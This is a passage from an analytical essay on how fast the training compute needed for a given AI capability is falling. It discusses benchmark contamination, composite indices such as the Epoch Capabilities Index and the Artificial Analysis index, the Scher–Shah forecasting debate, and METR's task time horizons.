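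Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, looked for this effect by comparing how GPT-3-series models and several open models performed on datasets released before and after the models' training data was collected, controlling for difficulty. The models did better on the older datasets. On classification tasks that could not have leaked, they rarely did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. Current models are far more capable, but any test older than a model's training data can still have this problem.

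Writing new questions prevents leakage, but it does not remove the advantage of practising the same kind of question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured that advantage in 56 base models (models that have only been pre-trained) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe practices that could amount to preparing for tests. For instance, the developers of Qwen and Olmo mixed instruction examples into the pre-training text, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mix partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

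With the same pre-training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school math problems. In the middle of the illustrative curve above, gaining 7 points takes almost twice the compute.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all 56 models on the same task-related data before testing them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models improved far more, which suggests that the newer ones had already had much of this kind of training.

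As a check, they tried to reproduce the original gap using only older models. Copies that received the practice beat the unmodified versions by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. The gap disappeared again after they trained both groups on the task.

Another experiment suggests that leaked questions were not the main cause. Testers usually give ARC and HellaSwag in "cloze" form, in which they don't show the model a list of options and instead take whichever answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In this form the newer models led by about a point at most. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the lead grew to 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Giving MMLU in cloze form cut the newer models' lead from 7 points to less than 1. The newer models seem to have become better at answering multiple-choice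 questions, since memorizing leaked questions should have helped them in both forms.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much practice had inflated progress by plotting the best score available at each level of compute, with and without the newer models. The area between the two curves shrank about sixfold once all the models had the same practice.

This does not mean that developers made almost no progress. To make many of the newer models cheaper to run, developers kept them small for their training compute and trained them on more text than is optimal for learning. Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which took similar pre-training compute but costs far more to use. A measure of training compute does not count that saving. Practice can also help people who use a model without fine-tuning it, if it makes the model better at answering their kind of question. For people who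 plan to fine-tune the model anyway, the scores after equal practice are more informative.

Epoch AI guesses that training aimed at benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalize to some extent. The sixfold reduction suggests a larger correction, at least for open base models of that period on MMLU and GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar patterns on five more benchmarks and in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

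The result of this correction can depend on the practice material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that the same base model can score quite differently after training on different reasoning datasets. MMLU's practice set concentrates on reading comprehension, although the test covers general knowledge. In specialist fields such as clinical decision-making, experts would have to write the practice material, which is expensive. The paper instead proposes preparing models through reinforcement learning at test time, which needs no separate training set.

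### Prompts, tools and reasoning tokens

The cloze experiment also shows that question format can determine whether any progress is measurable. For an MMLU score to serve as a fixed threshold, testers have to give every model the same form of question and the same number of worked examples in the prompt. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues followed a public leaderboard's settings of 5 examples for MMLU, 25 for ARC and 10 for HellaSwag.

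The same applies to tools. A model that can run code may solve arithmetic problems it would otherwise get wrong, and one that can search the web may find facts it never learned, or the test itself. If only the later models have tools, part of the apparent fall in training compute is due to the tools.

The computation a model uses during the test is harder to hold fixed. An image classifier like AlexNet uses the same amount for every picture, whereas a language model can write a few words or many pages of reasoning before it answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, reported that gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss-20b, used 21 million tokens on its set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 used about twice as many, and o4-mini at its high setting used about four times as many. Separating reasoning models from the rest is not enough, because Kimi K2, which is not a reasoning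 model, also used more tokens than gpt-oss-120b.

Two models from Alibaba show how much this can matter. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 8.6 × 10²⁴ with a rough allowance for post-training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, came out about seven and a half months later. Its training took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, one-eleventh of the older model's total with post-training, yet it outperforms that model when reasoning is switched on. An 11-fold reduction in seven and a half months would mean that the compute needed halves every 2.2 months.

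But the newer model generated about 60 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis's benchmarks, while the older one generated 8.5 million. At typical prices from outside providers in late 2025, running the tests cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one. The newer model was therefore about 11 times more expensive to test, even though training it had cost about 11 times less money.

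The newer model, however, did only about a third as much arithmetic as the older one, even though it wrote seven times as many tokens, because so few of its parameters are active. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the older model needed about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations for its answers and the newer one about 4 × 10¹⁷. This rough count leaves out the extra computation that attention requires for long chains of reasoning. Prices also depend on providers' margins and on the memory needed to hold all 30 billion parameters, so they can be a poor guide to computation.

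### Whether the cost of answering matters

Some analysts leave out inference compute when estimating how soon dangerous abilities will become widely available. A single dangerous task may be cheap to run, even with long reasoning. For example, researchers who used language models to develop cyber exploits spent about $24 per success. Someone with a large budget would care much more about whether a model can do the task at all than about whether it uses seven times as many tokens.

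This argument is weaker for ordinary use, where people run a model repeatedly. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so inference compute matches training compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. A reasoning model that writes seven times as many tokens per answer reaches that point after about a seventh as many answers. A company choosing a model for millions of routine requests may care more about the cost of inference than the cost of training. Even for dangerous tasks, the argument depends on the tasks being short, since a long project with many failed attempts could take a lot of inference.

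Inference also matters when forecasters ask whether AI systems could speed up AI research. Tadepalli models automated researchers running on a fixed stock of chips, so the pace of research depends on how much they produce per unit of inference compute. But the simulation's efficiency figures come largely from published studies, including Ho and colleagues' and Erdil and Besiroglu's, which measured savings in training. Savings in inference can be smaller, as with the two Qwen models, where the saving was 11-fold in training but only about threefold in the operations needed to answer.

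## Holding a composite index fixed

Developers can prepare for a single test, and within a year or two most tests become too easy to separate the best models. Combining many tests into one number reduces both problems. Analysts have used two such indices, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, to measure how fast training gets cheaper. The two indices combine test scores in different ways.

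### An average and a fitted scale

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same tests under the same conditions, and its index is a weighted mean of the scores. In late 2025 the index had ten equally weighted tests. The November 2026 version has nine, and knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each get a quarter of the weight.

An average is easy to understand, but it treats a point on one test as equal to a point on any other with the same weight. By late 2025, leading models were probably near the highest score they would ever get on MMLU-Pro. They had more room to improve on τ²-Bench, where a model acts as a customer service agent. Ten more points on either test would have raised the index by one point, although gaining them on MMLU-Pro would have been much harder.

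An average also requires every model to take every test. The ECI avoids this by estimating how hard the tests are and how capable the models are together. It borrows the idea from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams. Suppose one model has taken tests 1 and 2, and another has taken tests 2 and 3. If they do equally well on test 2, but the first model gets 80% on test 1 and the second gets 20% on test 3, then test 3 is probably harder than test 1. With enough overlaps like this, all the models and tests can go on one scale.

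Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ImageNet formula. C is the model's capability, which is its value on the index. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

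WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. An increase in ECI from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Because of its steeper slope, ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty better, while WeirdML remains informative over a wider range.

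In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. The fit uses no release dates or training compute, so comparing the resulting capability estimates with compute isn't circular.

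### Why the scale needs an anchor

The scores alone don't determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each C − D unchanged, so the expected scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose a zero point and a unit.

Ho, Denain and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point of the ECI is therefore arbitrary, and only differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-5's score is about 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but that doesn't mean it is 15% more capable.

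A single number describes most models fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula accounts for about 81% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 25, 71%. The formula's errors follow a pattern in which Claude models do better than their capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the main ways in which scores vary together, shows the same pattern.

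A single scale works even less well for comparing models with people. Most people solve nearly all of ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore replaces the single scale with four skill axes.

### From capability to a halving time

To get from capability to compute, Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

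C = k × ln F + b.

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less compute, so

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 × k/Δb.

The index's arbitrary anchor doesn't affect the halving time, because k and Δb are both in units of capability and rescaling the index changes them by the same factor.

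The first step is to estimate k from families of models that share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. Their average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Once k is known, b for any other model is C − k × ln F. Among models that set a capability record when they came out, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year, halving every 4.6 months. This is roughly twice the yearly rate that the 2024 study of perplexity found for pre-training alone.

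The average hides large differences between the three families. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also reports two regressions that estimate k from all the models with known compute:

| Source of k | k | Yearly fall in compute | 95% interval | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line through all models | 0.22 | 2.7× | 1.1 to 6.5× | 8.4 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1 to 10× | 6.0 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2 to 10× | 5.2 |
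| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6× | 1 to 50× across families | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7 to 50× | 2.8 |
| Regression on compute and date | about 0.12 | 20× | 7 to 40× | 2.8 |

The result depends heavily on k because k enters the calculation twice. Suppose capability at the frontier rises by g a year while the logarithm of compute rises by h. Extra compute explains kh of the gain, which leaves g − kh for better recipes. Dividing by k converts this remainder to compute, with an exponent of g/k − h. With a lower k, better recipes account for more of the gain, and each unit of that gain is equivalent to more compute.

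Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate g at 0.55 units a year. At that value, lowering k from 0.20 to 0.12 multiplies the yearly fall in compute by about 6, close to the actual difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The estimate of g is fairly stable. It mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 when they dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted the scale 100 times.

They trust the Llama 3.1 estimate less than the other two because it implies much faster progress than earlier studies found, but they had no strong reason to exclude it. Twelve models from one company are little evidence for a number that affects the result so much. The method also assumes that other developers' models improve with compute at the same rate as Meta's.

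Fitting a single line of capability against compute to all the models avoids relying on Meta but biases the estimate, because newer models usually have both more compute and better recipes. The fit attributes some of the benefit of better recipes to compute, so k comes out too high and estimated progress too slow.

Adding the release date to the regression is meant to separate the two, but compute and date rise together, as they do in the perplexity data. The estimate jumps from about 3× to 20×, and the two intervals do not overlap. Neither interval includes uncertainty about the formula itself.

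Whitfill's objection, that developers differ in the quality of their methods, applies directly to the regression with dates and could bias its rate in either direction. The calculation based on families is less exposed because it gives each model its own b, but it still requires choosing which models' b to follow over time. Following the models with the highest b so far, instead of those with the highest capability, raises the central estimate from 6× to 9× a year.

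Whether to include distilled models is another choice of this kind. Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude them because a distilled model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher. Including them adds a fourth model family, Qwen 2.5, to the estimate of k and gives about 5× a year. The change is small, but developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so the supposedly undistilled group probably contains some distilled models.

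### Comparing models in the same capability band

Ho, Denain and colleagues also took the "lines on a graph" approach, which needs no formula relating capability to compute. They used overlapping capability bands 0.3 units wide and fitted a line only in bands where at least three models remained.

The ten bands that qualified gave yearly falls in compute ranging from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. Shifting a band by a tenth of a unit, which is only about two months of progress at the frontier, can change the result greatly. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gives 300× a year, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gives 10×.

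The width of the bands also introduces error. Each band spans 0.3 units of capability, which at the average k corresponds to a sixfold difference in compute. If the first model is at the top of a band, a later one at the bottom could use a sixth of the compute without any improvement in methods. Selecting models with low compute will tend to favor the lower end of the band. Narrower bands would reduce this error but leave too few models to fit a line.

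Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried the reverse, holding compute roughly fixed and measuring how much capability rose. The results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4. At k = 0.168, that median is equivalent to an 11-fold yearly fall in compute, close to the median from the bands. They treat both results as rough checks because each line is based on so few models.

### Testing for benchmark gaming

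An index of many tests should be harder to game than a single test, but developers can still prepare for the benchmarks that everyone reports. To check for this, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated each model's capability twice, once from nine benchmarks for which at least one of eight leading developers had published a score, and once from ten for which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult.

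The models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that developers report. To see whether chance could explain this, Ho, Denain and colleagues repeatedly split the benchmarks at random and measured the difference each time. A random split produced a difference at least as large 10% to 37% of the time (p = 0.1 to 0.37), depending on which benchmark anchored the scale. The test therefore found no statistically significant evidence of gaming.

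It does not rule out an effect large enough to matter. A difference of 0.12 units is under three months of progress at the frontier, but at k = 0.168 it has the same effect as doubling the training compute. If gaming had risen from zero to that level within a year, it would have doubled the measured yearly fall. A constant amount of gaming would not change the trend, since it would raise old and new scores equally.

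The effect may also be larger for open-weight models, which anyone can download, than for models on average. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models prepare for benchmarks more aggressively. The earlier experiment also suggests this, since most of the newer open models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K disappeared when models had equal practice. Open-weight models often have published training details, so any calculation that needs compute relies heavily on them.

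### The MIRI estimate for 2023 to 2025

The fastest of the well-known estimates comes from comparing models directly. In the MIRI analysis, Aaron Scher took training compute from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis index. He set a threshold at every five points on the index and fitted a line for each in the same way. Thresholds avoid one weakness of the bands, because a later model that scores slightly below the threshold does not qualify.

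The table shows the yearly fall for each threshold. The last column shows how much the fall changes if any one of the models on the line is removed and others take its place. Scher did not run this check where only two models were on the line.

| Index score | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute | Range with one model left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× | 9 to 22× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 1.2 to 10 million× |
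| 15 | 6 | 11× | 8 to 13× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× | 8 to 33× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× | 50 to 320× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× | 14 to 26× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× | 21 to 9,500× |
| 40 | 6 | 16× | 9 to 17,000× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 3,300 to 210,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× | |
| 55 | 2 | 11× | |
| 60 | 2 | 6× | |

The median of these rates is 16×, and their weighted mean is 57×. For the mean, Scher averaged the logarithms of the rates, weighting each by a judgment of how informative its threshold is. The three highest thresholds get no weight.

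Much of the gap between 16× and 57× comes from the threshold of 45. Without it, the same weights give about 25×. The line for that threshold covers less than seven months, from February to September 2025. The figure of 30,000× comes from extending the roughly 330-fold fall in that period to a full year. The line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with far less estimated compute. Scher acknowledges that a week of research cannot explain that difference.

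The lowest thresholds have a different weakness. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the earliest model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 or 20, so all four lines start from it. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored 8.3, but no one had a usable estimate of its compute. Treating GPT-4's compute as the amount originally needed to score 5 makes the later savings look too large.

Scher concluded from the last column that single outliers were not the main reason for the fast rates, because the low ends of the ranges mostly stay high. This is reasonable for the thresholds of 5, 15 and 30, where the rates hardly change. But for the threshold of 45, a range starting at 3,300× shows only that no single model explains the fast rate. The whole line can still be misleading if the first few models were wasteful.

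The results also depend on which compute estimates are included. Scher's main results use the estimates that Epoch AI labels confident or likely. With only the confident ones, the median falls to 13× and the weighted mean to 47×. Using every available estimate raises the median to 70×, mostly because Grok 4 then becomes the first model to pass several high thresholds. The line for one of those thresholds falls by a factor of more than 10¹⁶ a year.

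Selecting low-compute models makes such errors worse. In an early version, a few mistaken database entries pushed the overall estimate to around 200×, until Scher corrected them by hand. The entries also mostly cover pre-training compute. Scher thinks this makes hardly any difference for most of the models, since their post-training probably took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training, but Grok 4 is an exception.

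### What the critics conceded and what they did not

Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who also worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued that the high numbers came from two models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. Their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, he said, so almost any competent successor would seem like a breakthrough. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong, but noted that removing two models had still changed the mean considerably.

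The underlying point still holds. It is another form of Whitfill's objection, since a developer that uses more compute than necessary sets a starting point that is a poor measure of the state of the art. Shah suggested reporting two separate rates, one for catching up with models like Grok and Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini. There is barely enough data for this, because the companies behind the second group rarely publish their training compute. OpenAI's o1, for example, probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but the line starts at Grok 3 because there is no good estimate of o1's compute.

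Shah thought the method was unreliable because its results ranged from almost no progress to more than 10¹⁶× a year. Scher replied that this spread was a reason to doubt any particular number, but that most of the results were still well above the 3× a year Scher had previously believed. Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on other evidence, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

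Shah and Scher disagreed less about the direction of the bias. Shah expected newer models to benefit more from leaked questions, practice, and reasoning before they answer, which would exaggerate catch-up. Scher agreed about the first two but saw training a model to reason as progress like any other, except where it only shifts cost from training to use. Shah accepted, for the same purpose, that 3× a year was too low.

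Another commenter pointed out that some of the scores for older models were provisional estimates from Artificial Analysis, which did not explain how it made them. Scher found similar results using only models from July 2024 onwards, most of which had gone through the actual tests. The median was 17× and the weighted mean about 70×.

Scher criticised the *Rosetta Stone* paper for putting its direct comparison in an appendix. That comparison covers more models than the twelve that supply k in the main estimate, so a shortage of data is a poor reason to prefer the main one. Scher also saw no reason to exclude distilled models from a measure of catch-up, since a developer trying to catch up can use them. This is a sound argument for a regulator who wants to know when others will be able to afford an ability, but it does not help someone asking how much further the frontier would move with compute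 held fixed.

### A forecast for September 2026

To make the estimate testable, Scher based a forecast on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025. The model scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would reach a score of 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, one-twentieth as much, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Shah instead predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about one-thirteenth of the DeepSeek model's compute, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

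No one appears to have published a resolution of either forecast. One obstacle is that the score of 65 belonged to version 3.0 of the index. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 in January 2026, the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Even in August 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63. Someone looking for a score of 65 on the current scale would have wrongly concluded that no model of any size had matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

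A fair resolution would require running the old tests on new models trained with little compute. The ECI is a possible substitute because it puts old and new models on the same scale. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page gives the model an ECI of 144. The model ranked 10th of 142 tracked models at its release and has since fallen to 100th of 242. Many models have overtaken it, but the ranking does not show how much compute their training took.

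Small models have become much stronger. Willison (2026) reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the version of the index then in use, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. That score is very probably higher than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would have achieved on the same tests.

But a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. If Qwen 3.8 27B uses all its parameters for every token, 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough to train it on only about 1.2 trillion tokens of text. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. Training the newer model on that much text would take about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the top of Scher's interval and not far below what DeepSeek used.

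### An index score is not a fixed capability

None of the ten tests in version 3.0 remains in its original form in the November 2026 version. Artificial Analysis changed the tests in stages, according to its version history. In January 2026 it removed MMLU-Pro and two other tests and added three new ones. In June it replaced three tests with harder versions and dropped another. It also gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

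The changes came faster in the autumn. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly mastered it, and added two tests of office work. The firm also doubled the share of the index that relies on private test material, to 40%, to make the index harder to game. It replaced two more tests later that month. Version 5.0 followed in October, with new tests of coding, science and general knowledge.

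Changing how answers are graded can change scores even when the tests stay nearly the same. For version 4.1.1 in August 2026, Artificial Analysis updated one test and used a different AI model to mark the answers to three others. It reported that most models' scores changed by less than a point, but one of Meta's models gained 2.7 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In November the firm regraded a physics test for every model after the test's creators made its grading more robust.

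The firm applies each revision to all the scores it currently publishes, so models on the same version remain comparable, but combining scores from different versions can mislead. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* copies each model's official total from the site, because recalculating it from the published components can give a different result.

One reason is AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that makes up 15% of the current index. Graders compare models' work in pairs, and each model gets an Elo rating from the results, as in chess. Later comparisons can change a model's published rating, but the index keeps the rating the model had when Artificial Analysis added it. A 100-point increase in Elo adds 0.75 points to a model's index score.

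Even if one version of the index is used throughout, the measured rate depends on which version it is. Almost no developers in 2023 trained models for tasks that take many steps with software tools. An index that emphasises such tasks gives those older models low scores and makes the compute that the old recipes would have needed look very large. Scher defends this by arguing that people in late 2026 care about the tasks of late 2026. That suits a buyer who wants a model for current work, but a rule about a particular dangerous ability should keep the level where it was, even if the industry has lost interest in the tests that define it.

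The ECI handles new benchmarks better, because a harder test enters the scale with its own difficulty and does not lower every score. But Epoch AI refits the whole scale whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if no one has retested it. By the *Rosetta Stone* paper's figures, each ECI point corresponds to roughly a quarter more compute, so a shift of a point or two could noticeably change which models count as having caught up.

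Epoch AI has also changed the method since the original paper, which used least squares to get a single best estimate. Epoch AI says the current version is Bayesian and gives each model a 90% interval. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, since it is hard to estimate capability precisely from scores near either end. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition.

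When Epoch AI launched the index, it anchored the value of 150 to GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. AIgazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that the index later switched to each model's best result across all settings. If this applies to GPT-5, 150 now represents somewhat stronger performance than it did at launch, and reaching it may take more inference compute.

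## Holding usefulness in real work fixed

People care about an index score mainly as a sign of what they could get done with a model. An analyst can try to hold that usefulness fixed directly. A cheaper model then counts as equal to the original if it could replace the original across the work people actually give it. Its bug fixes, spreadsheets and legal summaries would have to be at least as good, and need no more checking and correcting.

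No one can fully observe how useful a model is in real work. Users rarely send the same work to both the original model and a cheaper one, and the cheaper model may match the original on nearly every request but still be no substitute for it for someone whose job consists of the remaining requests. Researchers therefore use proxies, each of which holds something different fixed.

### What can stand in for usefulness

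One stand-in is the length of the tasks a model can complete, which fixes difficulty and measures it in human working time.

Expert grading instead fixes the quality of a finished piece of work. For the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of projects on which the AI's work was at least as good.

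Holding user preference fixed means comparing models by which one people would choose, and that choice depends on what they ask for. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than its Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. Users in a survey might therefore rate the two equally on everyday requests but prefer Fable for long projects.

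One option is to hold economic output fixed, meaning the value of what people produce with a model. This comes closest to the definition, but output also depends on prices and on how far companies have adopted AI, so a model's measured usefulness can change while the model stays the same. Economic output can also lag far behind a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, yet Epoch AI observed that AI's economic effects remained muted.

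Of these four measures, only task length has produced an estimate in Epoch AI's list of published efficiency rates.

### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the task length at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

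METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve of success against task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months.

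A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything that takes a person two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A cheaper model with the same horizon could succeed at a different third.

The growth of the horizon is more certain than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. It could still be wrong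 if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

### From a horizon trend to a halving time

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) mainly predicts what would happen to the horizon if compute grew more slowly. An appendix uses the same framework to estimate efficiency progress.

They assume that the horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency gain. The horizon then grows at the rate

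growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A),

where all growth rates are in logarithms. The elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which the horizon rises when compute rises by 1% and the recipe stays the same. Rearranging gives

growth of A = (growth of Y) / ε − growth of C.

This is the calculation from the composite index, g/k − h, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of the capability score.

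Whitfill and colleagues estimated ε, the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute, from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but hardly in training recipe. They measured the Llama horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally would, and inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores. They estimated ε at about 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer.

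As a rough example, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. With an elasticity of 0.454, that growth requires 13.7 times as much effective compute each year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, better methods and data must supply the remaining factor of 3.0. Using their own data, Whitfill and colleagues estimate this factor at 3.5 a year, which halves the compute needed every 6.6 months. Their 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37. Epoch AI rounds the estimate to 3 in its list, with an interval from 2 to 40.

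That agrees with the threefold rate from perplexity, but it also includes gains from post-training. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the result depends heavily on the period. Tadepalli reports that the horizon on METR's updated tasks has doubled every 131 days since 2023. With the other round numbers unchanged, this gives a 16-fold fall in compute each year. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, which would give a 36-fold fall.

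The period also explains an apparent conflict with the composite index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that its capability score predicts the logarithm of the horizon well (R² = 0.85), with each unit of the score adding 3.69 to the logarithm. On that score's scale, an elasticity of 0.454 is a k of 0.12, the same as the Llama 3.1 figure that gave a 20-fold yearly fall. The two calculations therefore use the same gain from extra compute, but their results differ because the index's frontier trend converts to a horizon that doubles about every four months, not every seven.

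### What the conversion assumes

The elasticity has to stay constant as compute grows, so the horizon must be a power law of effective compute. On a logarithmic plot, the Llama and Qwen results are close to straight lines but level off somewhat at the top. Part of the reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had relatively little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised R² from 0.91 to 0.95. A curve whose elasticity declines with compute fitted slightly better still, with an R² of 0.97. If the elasticity at the frontier were 0.35, the threefold rate in the round-number example would become 6.6-fold.

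Taking the elasticity from families of models avoids the selection problem that Whitfill had found in Ho and colleagues' regression. But this approach relies heavily on two families of open models, and Whitfill and colleagues caution that their estimate may not apply to others.

The calculation also attributes gains from inference to training. Models such as o1 and o3 began to use more compute while answering, and the 2025 METR paper lists this shift among the factors that could change the trend. If a model completes longer tasks partly because it reasons for longer, the formula counts the whole improvement as more efficient training.

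The calculation infers the fall in required compute from how quickly the frontier rose. None of its models had to reach an old horizon with less compute. If better methods help large models more than small ones, a developer trying to reproduce a one-hour horizon will save less compute than the formula implies.

### The gap between scores and real work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and scorable by a program, but most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR's testers also start with little context, like a new hire, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do what an employee who knows the project does in a day. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

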